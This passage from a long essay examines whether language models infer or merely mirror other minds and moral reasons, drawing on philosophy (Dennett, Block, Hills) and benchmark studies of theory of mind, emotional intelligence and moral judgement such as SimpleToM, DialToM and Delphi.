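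The evidence on emotions is better, and Goldman's defenders now rely on it more. But feeling disgust at the sight of a disgusted face would tell Tom only that someone is disgusted, not why, and it wouldn't help him recognize relief that a friend is hiding. Simulation theory doesn't depend on mirror neurons, since Tom can deliberately imagine being Ana whether or not they contribute, but mirror neurons support the fourth view much less than they seemed to 20 years ago.

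### Learning norms by copying

The second reason to doubt the contrast is that hardly anyone works out their society's norms from first principles. Children copy what others do, and adults correct them. A judgement that began in imitation can still be sound. Otherwise, most people's judgements about queueing, table manners and keeping promises would be worthless.

Critics of language models can accept all this. Their complaint is that a child adds something to the copying and a model may not.

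One candidate is attention to reasons. In a 2002 experiment, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 14-month-old infants an adult who switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants later used their own foreheads. When she was holding a blanket around herself, only 21% did. The infants seemed to think the odd method was worth copying only if she had chosen it. Markus Paulus and colleagues (2011) offered a simpler explanation. The adult with free hands had rested them on the table, and infants need to do the same to lean forward, so her movement was easier for them to match.

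Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box, with some useless steps included. When the box was transparent and the steps visibly did nothing, the chimpanzees mostly left them out, but the children kept them in. Copying without understanding the purpose is therefore a normal part of how people learn customs, and it would be unfair to treat it as peculiar to machines.

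Children also expect other people to follow what they have copied. Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) showed two- and three-year-olds a new game and then had a puppet play it wrongly. Many of the children protested, the three-year-olds more explicitly. They treated the way an adult had played as the way a player ought to play. The children in Turiel's studies, who thought hitting was wrong even if a teacher allowed it, may have noticed for themselves that hitting hurts. But adults also tend to explain the rule against hitting differently from a rule about talking in class.

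A language model first learns to predict text, which is roughly like copying, and then human raters reward some of its answers, which is roughly like correction. The text also contains people's reasons for their norms, but it is harder to say what the model does with those reasons. The models that Strimling and colleagues tested in 2025 extended norms to unusual situations, but they seemed to miss the purpose of one norm when they marked down mumbling in a cinema.

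Children and language models are least comparable in how much practice they have had. The children in Rakoczy's study had only just learned the game, so they had to extend a few examples by themselves. A language model has been trained on many complaints about people who break rules, so if it objects to a cheat, it may be extending a norm or repeating a complaint. A child who hits someone also sees the other child cry, while a model has only descriptions of harm. A model could still go beyond its examples as a child does, but its fluent disapproval is much weaker evidence of this than a child's protest.

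### The intentional stance

Dennett's own view raises a more radical doubt about the contrast between inference and imitation. In *True Believers*, he describes the *intentional stance*, a strategy for predicting a system's behaviour. This means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. For example, a player who attacks a chess program's queen expects the program to save it, and doesn't need to know anything about the code.

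Dennett holds that a system is a believer in the full sense if this strategy predicts its behavior reliably across many situations. He thinks having a belief is more like having style or talent than like having a virus, an internal fact that outsiders can only guess at. On his view, the question of whether a system has a belief sometimes has a clear answer and sometimes depends on what one wants to know.

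Dennett doesn't think we can attribute any belief to anything, because he thinks correct attributions pick out real patterns in behavior. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics. A human overhears a woman on the phone asking her husband to pick up some wine on his way home, and predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying a man and a bottle. The prediction comes true whichever road he takes. The Martians could calculate the same arrival, but without the idea of wanting wine they would miss the pattern that made the human's prediction so easy.

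In 2023, someone who assumed that GPT-4 knew what story characters could see would have predicted its answers to the original false-belief stories very well. The same assumption would have failed for the versions with transparent containers, where assuming that GPT-4 would give its usual answer would have worked better. Altered scenarios therefore also test whether the intentional stance works for a language model. Dennett's view gives no reason to credit a model with theory of mind just because it passes the familiar stories.

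If a model passed every altered test, Dennett's followers would see no further question about whether it really modelled minds. Ned Block's best-known thought experiment challenges the step from passing tests to modelling minds.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagines a machine that can hold any typed conversation of up to an hour. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour. A large team of programmers writes down every such conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats this after each new sentence, so after the questioner's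 second sentence it looks for conversations that begin with the three lines so far.

The machine would pass every test that uses an altered story short enough to fit into the hour, and would say the right thing about Ana's relief. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares it to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of how well he plays.

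If Block is right, two systems could behave identically even though only one was intelligent. There would then be a further fact beyond their behavior after all, about how each system produces its replies.

An obvious reply is that nobody could build the table. Block himself considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, with 100 sentences in an hour, which gives

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

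There are far more possible conversations than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up only about 10¹² bits, so it can't be looking up whole conversations. To handle so many possible inputs with so little storage, it must have some structure it can reuse. The computer scientist David Dowe and the philosopher Alan Hájek have proposed adding a requirement for this kind of compression to tests of machine intelligence.

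Block answers that his target is a claim about what intelligence is, so a machine that is only logically possible is enough to refute it. He also says that anyone who excludes the table because of how it works has accepted his main conclusion, that internal processing matters. This second answer seems right to methodological sceptics. It creates a difficulty for supporters of the fourth view, because they can't appeal to compression and also insist that only behaviour counts.

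Other philosophers doubt that the machine lacks intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, supposes that scientists have written a program that models a human mind. A computer could then convert that program into an equivalent table without anyone composing the replies. The table would be a faster version of the program, and McDermott argues that anyone who attributes mental states to the original program should attribute them to the table too. Hanoch Ben-Yami raises a different objection in *Behaviorism and psychologism*. He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but thinks that its use of language shows this, not its inner workings.

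The argument from size is convincing evidence that actual language models don't literally look up their answers, but it doesn't establish that they infer. Compression forces a model to have some structure, which may be the wrong one. "If the story has a misleading label, answer with the label" is a compact rule that covers thousands of stories, and Ullman's transparent bag exposed this shortcut. A rule that keeps track of who has seen what would cover more cases, but it is harder to learn. Only altered scenarios or measurements of a model's internal activity can show which rule it has.

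### Who does the inferring?

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, suggest talking about chatbots' beliefs and feelings without taking them literally, by describing a chatbot as playing a character. Training and the developer's instructions establish the character of a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as that character would.

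They illustrate this with a guessing game. A user tells a chatbot to think of an object, then asks yes-or-no questions about it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. Unlike a person, who would normally have chosen the object at the start, the chatbot was never committed to one, and its claim to have thought of something was part of the role it was playing.

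This makes it unclear whether the model or the character infers Ana's feelings. Suppose a user asks for a story in which a tactless uncle consoles her, and the model has him tell her to cheer up because she'll win next year. The uncle has misread Ana, who is relieved. The model may have inferred her relief and made him miss it, or it may have reproduced what uncles in stories usually say.

Milička and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in false-belief tasks, and found that the answers became more accurate as the age of the simulated child rose. A wrong answer can therefore come from the character the model is playing rather than from a lack of ability. Right answers are stronger evidence of ability, because a model can't consistently give a character better answers than it could work out itself, unless it has answers to copy.

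For most purposes, it makes sense to attribute the inference to the model and the opinions to the character. Researchers can check the inference by having the model play several characters and changing the facts about Ana's father for each. If the answers about her feelings change with the facts whichever character is speaking, the ability isn't specific to one character. But when the assistant says it is "so happy" for her, that may only be a line that suits its character.

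### How widely an ability holds

If the fourth view is right, the question of whether a system infers or mirrors often has no either-or answer. We can still ask how many kinds of change in a situation its answers correctly reflect. A program that echoes Ana is right only when she says how she feels. A program that offers sympathy to everyone who loses a prize doesn't need to be told how they feel, but it is wrong about people who dreaded winning. A program that also considers people's goals gets those cases right, but it may still be wrong when a feeling depends on a false belief, as when Ana thinks she won because a website wrongly named her the winner.

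People also have gaps, such as Tom's tendency to assume that others share his ambitions. A system can generalize well in some ways and poorly in others, as Claude did on the altered stories of de Haan and colleagues, and a single score would not show this difference.

Differences of degree can have serious consequences. Suppose one entrant in a hundred dreads winning. A program that offers sympathy to every loser will be right about 99% of the time, and so will a friend who misjudges people at random once in a hundred conversations. But the program will respond wrongly to everyone in Ana's position, whereas the friend will usually understand them.

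## Whether a model's predictions, explanations and actions agree

Some tests ask different questions about the same story, instead of changing the story and repeating the question as altered-scenario tests do. Tom knew what Ana wanted, so he could predict that she wouldn't appeal, and he could decide not to offer her help with an appeal. If he hadn't known what she wanted but had seen her let the deadline pass, he could have worked out that she might not want the prize. If Tom understands Ana, these conclusions should be consistent, because they all rely on the same ideas about how wants and beliefs lead people to act.

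*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes one way to formalise those ideas, as a network of causes. What a person sees affects what they believe, and what they believe and want affects what they do. The same network can be used to predict actions, make plans and infer the causes of an action. A system that reproduced patterns might answer each kind of question from different familiar texts, so its answers could disagree. A system could pass a test of agreement without thinking as people do, since even a mistaken theory of how people behave can be applied consistently.

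### From an action back to a want

A man believes that the box beside him holds only apples and that a basket across the room holds oranges. He walks to the basket. How likely is it that he dislikes apples?

Say that a man who dislikes apples would make this walk with a probability of 0.9, and a man who likes them with a probability of 0.1, since he might just fancy an orange. Say also that, before he moved, he was equally likely to like or dislike apples. Bayes' rule then gives

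P(dislikes | walks) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9

If a model accepts the first three numbers but puts the chance that he dislikes apples at 0.4, its answers are inconsistent, so at least one of them must be wrong, whatever real people are like.

The result depends on the starting probability, though. If one man in ten dislikes apples, the same walk raises the probability only to 0.5. An answer of 0.4 would be right if about 7% of men disliked them. So a tester has to find out what starting probability the model used, or state one in the question, before calling 0.4 a mistake.

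### Fruit and films

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, applied this idea to the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they tested in November 2024. They argue that theory of mind counts as a "theory" only if one set of principles both predicts and explains behaviour, and they set three criteria for it. Coherence means combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically to predict actions. Abstractness means doing this in the same way when the setting changes. Consistency means that the actions a model predicts fit the beliefs and desires it infers from actions.

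In their fruit world, a character named Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, and his beliefs about the contents may be false. He likes both fruits or dislikes one of them. The researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, asked which container Jason would open, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer.

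To test coherence, they compared these answers with those of a rule-based program that chose as a rational person would, and with simpler versions that ignored beliefs, desires or costs. GPT-4o's answers agreed most with the full program's. This test is easy to do well on, because walking to the basket makes sense only if Jason thinks the box holds nothing but a fruit he dislikes and the basket holds something better. That is true of 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so a program that always answered "box" would be right 85% of the time. But GPT-4o also correctly answered "basket" in some cases.

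The film world has the same structure, but the drawback is waiting instead of walking. The character is at a foreign film festival and doesn't speak the local language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or a mixture. If GPT-4o used the same abstract theory in both worlds, its answers in the fruit world should predict its answers in the film world almost perfectly.

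| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | .48 | .41 to .56 |
| Beliefs, from desires and the action | .78 | .68 to .85 |
| Desires, from beliefs and the action | .18 | .09 to .27 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | .39 | .20 to .57 |

Only the inferences about beliefs carried over well. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract theory of mind.

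The two worlds are less alike than intended, however. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action half of a mixed film. Waiting for a pure action film could therefore be sensible, although the matching choice in the fruit world would be to stay at the box. A reasoner who waited in the two cases of this kind, but otherwise made the same choices in both worlds, would get a correlation of .78 for actions. GPT-4o's correlation was .48, so the mismatch probably explains only part of the problem.

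The low figure for desires is weaker evidence, as the apple example shows. More people may dislike romances than oranges, and a model that assumed this would be right to draw different conclusions from the same choice. The starting assumption also matters a lot because almost everyone in these worlds takes the near option, so most choices reveal little about desires.

Muchovej and colleagues checked consistency in two ways. For the stricter check, they used Bayes' rule to calculate which beliefs and desires GPT-4o's predictions implied, and compared these with the ones it gave when asked directly. For the more lenient check, they gave GPT-4o a belief or desire it had inferred and tested whether it would predict the action that the inference was meant to explain. For example, if GPT-4o infers from Jason's walk that he dislikes apples, it should also predict that a Jason who dislikes apples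 would take that walk. Several different explanations can pass this check, but GPT-4o still fell short of near-perfect agreement in both worlds. The lenient check is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how common each desire is. The researchers call the model's predictions and inferences "unrelated", but falling short of near-perfect agreement doesn't show that.

They expect other language models to do no better, because such models have trouble inferring causes from statistical patterns. That is a guess, and developers have since released many stronger models. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on any of them. The closest recent result comes from *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), which tested models on 1,800 questions about what people think others believe. In September 2026, when prompted to reason step by step, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol got 59.4% right and Anthropic's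 Claude Opus 5.5 got 59.1%. A method called HopTrace raised the scores to 71.2% and 70.4%. Current models therefore still have trouble with beliefs about beliefs, but these scores don't measure whether each model's answers are consistent with one another.

### What Mary knows and what Mary does

Contradictions can also appear when no probabilities are involved. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, the crisps in a can have gone mouldy, and Mary takes the can to the supermarket checkout. The model must say whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. Mary can't see inside the can, so the correct answers are that she doesn't know, she will pay, and paying is reasonable. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on each question.

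The later version of the paper also covers two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.

| Model | What the person knows | What the person does | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o nearly always recognised that the person didn't know, yet it judged their behaviour unreasonable about 85% of the time. That is far below chance accuracy, which means it was systematically judging people by facts only the reader had. The ambiguity of "reasonable" may partly explain this, since buying mouldy crisps is in one sense a bad idea even for someone who couldn't have known. But most models also did poorly on the question about what Mary will do, which isn't ambiguous in that way.

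Prompting GPT-4o to think step by step raised its scores only somewhat, to 62.8% on behaviour and 39.2% on judgement. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox that has a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would put safety first and call animal control, without addressing how the neighbour could know about the snake.

Gu and colleagues got a larger improvement by repeating the question about what the person knew, together with the model's own answer, before asking the next question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. The model could use the belief when the prompt contained it, but often failed to consider it otherwise. For GPT-4o, the reminder raised the behaviour score to 82.8% but left judgement at 42.2%, so failing to consider the belief can't have been its only problem.

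In October 2026, Saxena and colleagues studied this gap between recognising a belief and using it. They used three fairly small models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the largest ones. On SimpleToM, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B recognised what people knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, a difference that can't be seen from its overall score of 51.5%. Gu and colleagues had earlier measured 88.1% and 38.5% for a model of the same name on the same questions. The gap is large in both studies, but its exact size evidently depends on how researchers prompt the model and score its answers.

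Saxena and colleagues asked whether the models lacked the ability to apply beliefs or had it but didn't use it. A reminder raised Llama's accuracy on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. Adding brief training on a related question and its answer raised it to 69.7%. Showing the model the answered question without training it worked nearly as well for behaviour, at 66.0%, but lowered its accuracy on judgement from 26.2% to 14.0%. A better theory of how knowledge affects behaviour should improve both, so this gain looks more like learning which kind of answer to give.

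On OpenToM, another test in the same study, which uses stories with several characters, the gap was never more than 8.5 percentage points. On DynToM, which asks how mental states change over time, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B did better on the applied questions than on those about recognising states. Even when the researchers supplied tables of the characters' mental states, it answered only 42.2% of all the DynToM questions correctly. A reminder therefore can't fix every failure, because some models have trouble using information they have already been given.

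*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) is an even stricter test that uses real conversations from counselling, emotional support and persuasion. In one task, 14 models read part of a conversation and identified what a speaker believed, wanted, intended, felt or knew, or how much they trusted the other person. Most got at least 80% right. In the other task, the models saw only a description of those mental states and had to choose which of four continuations followed. Most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, at about 83%. When weaker models received its written reasoning, their scores rose by up to 76 points.

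Yadav and colleagues withheld the conversation so that models couldn't choose a continuation just because it stayed on topic. This makes the task unusual, since Tom would never have to predict Ana's next remark without knowing what they had been talking about. The models may therefore do better in an ordinary conversation than their low scores suggest. Gemini 3 Pro's result also makes it hard to argue that language models in general can't predict behaviour from mental states.

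*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports "suggestive evidence" that language models integrate theory of mind with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what someone means beyond the literal words. This would be surprising if each skill came from a separate set of patterns, but a model with a shared skill may still fail to use it when it should.

### Making somebody believe something

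*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether a model can give a character a particular belief, whereas the usual false-belief task asks it to work out what a character believes. For example, the model may have to make Olivia believe that the bedside clock is in the cupboard when it is somewhere else. It can send characters in and out of rooms, move objects and change their condition, but it can't persuade characters through conversation. One solution is to let Olivia see the clock in the cupboard, send her out and then move it. The characters always do as they are told and notice what happens in front of them. Harder tasks involve beliefs about other people's beliefs or combine up to three goals. The study used 120 goals, each in five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception.

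Each task also had a question version. The researchers generated a story in which the goal came about, and the model had to answer every question about who believed what. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, with percentages calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought the beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
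| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

The four models did about equally well at answering questions, with GPT-5 last, but GPT-5 was far ahead when they had to act. The other three may understand the beliefs but plan badly, since acting required them to achieve several things at once without undoing any of them. Two older Claude models did very poorly at both answering and acting.

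GPT-5's answers to the questions about a task did little to predict whether it would succeed when it had to act. It brought the beliefs about in 82% of the tasks where it had answered every question correctly, and in 73% of those where it had got at least one wrong. Slater and colleagues suggest that developers increasingly train models to act as agents, which may make tasks in that format easier for them. Another possible reason is that the two versions of a task share a goal but not necessarily the same events. GPT-5 could choose its own route, while the question version might describe a more confusing one. A mismatch between the two is therefore not a contradiction in the way that GPT-4o's answers about Jason were.

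### Naming a feeling and responding to it

The most relevant study on emotions, *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a model that recognises feelings well also responds to them well. The researchers gave nine models 480 expert-written items in English and Chinese. On items with a correct answer, the models had to say what someone felt, whether or not the person showed it, what they would feel next, what reply would be socially appropriate, or how serious a crisis was. For the rest, the models held emotional conversations, and the researchers rated the models with the Elo system from chess, in which a model gains points when its reply is preferred to another model's.

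GPT-5 got 53.8% of the English questions right, the second-best score, but ranked eighth of nine models in conversation. Moonshot's Kimi K2 ranked first in conversation despite getting only 46.9% of the questions right. In direct comparisons, excluding draws, GPT-5's English replies beat Kimi K2's 1.4% of the time. Across all nine models, the English scores on questions and conversation are almost uncorrelated (about −0.1, calculated from the published figures), but nine models are too few to establish a general rule.

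For example, in one Chinese conversation, a woman had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, a model from ByteDance, wrote about how it must have felt to force a smile through the meal. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered a communication framework and a list of options. Lv and colleagues found that replies with stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel" tended to get lower ratings.

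The study can't quite establish that GPT-5 recognises feelings and then fails to use what it knows, because it compares average scores on different items. To find out, researchers would have to ask a model what the woman felt and then check whether its reply to her reflected the answer. In English conversations, GPT-5 also had the lowest rating of all nine models for natural expression but the second highest for helping people regulate their emotions. Its poor overall rank may therefore be due more to how it expresses itself than to a failure to understand.

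Every model scored lower on hidden emotions than on open ones. In English, GPT-5 scored 60.3% on open emotions and 31.9% on hidden ones. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying what is wrong with it, and the junior colleague asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models chose hurt as the junior colleague's emotion, but the correct answer was dissatisfaction. Lv and colleagues think that people state grievances openly in text but usually disguise resistance to a superior. If so, the models chose the emotion that usually appears in writing about unfair criticism and missed the resistance in the question.

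### People are inconsistent too

Defenders of language models can reply that people don't always apply what they know about others either. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides some evidence for this. In its story, Alice puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister moves the violin to a red container and then rearranges all the containers. Alice should look in the blue container, but people's answers gave that only 59–71%, apparently because knowing where the violin was affected their predictions. GPT-5, asked to predict how people would answer, expected 80–85%. It cited research findings on such tasks in about half of its reasoning traces, so it seems to have relied partly on what textbooks say about people.

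The human error here is the same kind that models make about Mary. In both cases, something the reader knows affects a prediction about somebody who doesn't know it. Most people may therefore be unable to reach the near-perfect agreement that Muchovej and colleagues demanded of GPT-4o. If so, GPT-4o's failure would be a poor way to distinguish it from a person, though that wouldn't show that it has a theory of mind. Supporting this reply requires a human baseline on the same tasks, and the studies differ in what they provide.

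| Study | What the models were compared with |
|---|---|
| Muchovej and colleagues | a rule-based program and the model's own answers |
| Gu and colleagues | answers approved by human annotators, and people's consistency across the questions |
| Yadav and colleagues | crowd workers for naming mental states, and experts on 20 forecasting items |
| Slater and colleagues | 40 people, who together attempted each of the 600 tasks once |
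| Lv and colleagues | an answer key and the other models' replies |

SimpleToM provides the most direct answer. Gu and colleagues report that people are more consistent than models across the three questions. Part of this advantage comes from how the stories were selected. The researchers kept a story only if three annotators agreed about what an unaware person would do, which could remove stories that confused people but not those that confused only models. Still, this filtering seems unlikely to explain GPT-4o's score of 15.3% on judgement.

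The expert baseline in DialToM rests on much less evidence. An expert chose the right continuation every time, but there were only 20 items, and one of the two people who attempted them was a co-author. Ordinary checkers often disagreed about the forecasting items, and only 54.3% of these passed the checks. The perfect score shows that the items can be solved, but not that most people would solve them.

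In the study by Slater and colleagues, GPT-5 was the only model to outperform people, who did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both people and models succeeded more often at creating true beliefs than false ones. The people had passed two simple tasks, which excluded anyone who hadn't understood the interface. They used a click-and-drag display, while the models worked from text. Slater and colleagues add that people's success varied less between settings, by about 1 percentage point compared with 5 for GPT-5. But with 120 tasks per setting, chance alone could produce a variation of up to about 4 points at GPT-5's success rate, so the smaller variation is weak evidence that people have a more general ability.

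The human participants never took the question version, so the study doesn't show whether people's answers predict their actions better than GPT-5's do. To find out, researchers would need to give the same people and models both versions with the same sequence of events. They should also check the direction of the errors, because occasional errors in either direction are compatible with having a theory of other minds, but regularly treating Mary as if she had read the first sentence of her own story is much harder to reconcile with one.

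## Whether a model can tell what matters morally in a new case

GPT-4o usually misjudged whether people like Mary, who bought the mouldy crisps, had behaved reasonably, because it ignored what they didn't know. A model can also reach the right verdict without using the facts that justify it, and a test that scores only verdicts would count that as a success.

The philosopher Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), calls what is missing in such a case moral understanding. In her example, a trustworthy friend tells Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat, that it is wrong. If the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. Hills thinks that moral understanding is a grasp of the reasons for a verdict, and that it consists of several abilities. Someone who has it can follow another person's explanation, explain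 the verdict in their own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons differ somewhat. If Eleanor understood, she could work out for herself what to think about oysters or lab-grown meat.

Language models are trained on the moral judgments of millions of such friends, along with their explanations. A good explanation from a model is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than the same explanation from Eleanor. Models can copy explanations more easily than they can copy the ability to handle new cases.

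### Advice that people rate highly

People often like the moral advice that language models give. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni et al., 2024), 299 American adults rated judgements of wrongdoing without being told that GPT-4 had written some of them. They rated GPT-4's judgements above the human ones on almost every measure, including trustworthiness, and its lead was larger for moral violations than for breaches of convention. When later asked to guess which judgements came from a computer, they did better than chance.

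Aharoni and colleagues suggested that a harder test would use human writers trained in ethics. Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (Scientific American, *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*). Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's.

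These results help predict whose advice people will follow. They are poor evidence of moral understanding, because readers see only one answer to one letter and can't tell whether the advice would have changed if a fact in the letter had been different. Readers may also reward clear and considerate prose. A columnist's reputation also rests on years of answering letters that nobody had answered before.

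### Delphi

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, shows what training on verdicts can achieve. Its developers further trained a general language model on about 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations. The examples came from five moral reasoning benchmarks, according to *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025). Users typed in an action, and Delphi returned a short verdict such as "it's rude".

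Delphi's verdicts reflected some morally relevant facts. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child okay, and killing a bear to please your child wrong. But users of the public demo soon reported that cheerful phrases could reverse its verdicts. Adding "if it makes everybody happy" to a question about genocide was enough to get approval. Presumably, words about happiness usually accompanied harmless actions in the training examples.

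Other systems shared Delphi's weakness. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study of language models with "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets. In that study, Albrecht and colleagues reversed the models' verdicts by rewording cases without changing their moral content. Kilov and colleagues compare predicting moral verdicts with predicting how people answer maths questions. A perfect predictor of those answers would repeat common mistakes, such as the belief that multiplication always makes a number larger, and wouldn't need to know any maths.

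### The facsimile problem

In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham publication, describes the paper and interviews one of its authors, the philosopher Joshua May. The paper distinguishes moral competence from moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers for whatever reason. May thinks people who talk about AI's "moral expertise" are assuming an ability that nobody has a test for yet.

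*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the *facsimile problem*, Haas and colleagues' term for the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. This is especially hard because the training data probably includes the standard dilemmas and decades of philosophers' commentary on them.

Haas and colleagues therefore want adversarial questions, which are new to the model and designed so that it can't succeed by guessing the expected answer. In their example, artificial insemination would make a man the half-brother of his own child, which could happen, for example, if an infertile man's father donated the sperm. The family tree resembles one produced by incest, but no relatives have had sex and the child has no unusual genetic risk from inbreeding. A model that condemned the plan as incest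 would be reacting to the resemblance. There may still be good objections, such as concerns about what the child will be told, and a competent adviser would raise those instead.

A second obstacle is that many considerations can bear on one case, and their importance depends on context. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie keeps a surprise party secret. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. The researchers propose varying both the morally relevant and irrelevant details in each question, as well as its wording and format. They mention models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

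### What a score of 90 can conceal

A hypothetical example shows why the substitutions are useful. A model judges 100 actions as permissible or wrong and gets 90 right. Testers then write two new versions of each case. One changes a fact so that the right verdict reverses. For example, a lie that hid a party now hides a gambling debt. The other changes a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the day of the week.

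| What the testers changed | Cases in which the verdict should change | Cases in which it did change |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant fact | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| An irrelevant detail | 0 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

The model changed its verdict in response to a relevant fact only 60 times, so at least 30 of its 90 correct verdicts stayed the same when the fact that justified them was gone. It judged all three versions correctly in at most 60 cases, and possibly in as few as 25. The number would be 25 if 10 of the 60 changes occurred in cases it had originally got wrong and all 25 needless changes fell among the other 50.

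Even the 60 percent figure may overstate how often the model responds to the relevant fact. If any edit, even an irrelevant one, changes its verdict a quarter of the time, only about 35 of the 60 percentage points reflect its response to that fact. Testers should also repeat some cases unchanged, because a chatbot's answer can vary from one run to the next.

Few published tests would uncover all this. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer. Only 28 checked whether verdicts were consistent across similar scenarios or repeated questions. About half asked for a justification, and a third examined whether models could weigh the morally relevant features of a case.

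Nearly all the papers gave models cases in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant details. By the survey's count, only one gave the model a raw stream of information and required it to identify the moral considerations itself. This is a serious gap, because people who ask for advice rarely know which details are important.

### Features flagged in advance and features buried in detail

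Kilov and colleagues tried to fill this gap with two experiments, first reported in June 2025. In the first, six models and a group of people without philosophical training answered questions about 12 published moral scenarios. They had to identify the relevant features, weight them, explain why each mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information they would want. Then 590 people compared pairs of answers and chose which was better at each of these tasks.

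The second experiment used 12 scenarios based on an unpublished collection of true-to-life stories. The researchers removed morally loaded language, so that readers had to find the relevant features among irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers.

The results come from a statistical model that gives each system a score *β*, with lay people's answers set at zero. The estimated chance that a system's answer beats the lay answer is

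e^β / (1 + e^β)

so a *β* of 0.33 means a 58% chance. The table converts the published scores for identifying relevant features.

| Who answered | Chance of beating the lay answer, published scenarios | Chance of beating the lay answer, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| OpenAI's o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
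| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Philosophers | not included | no significant difference |

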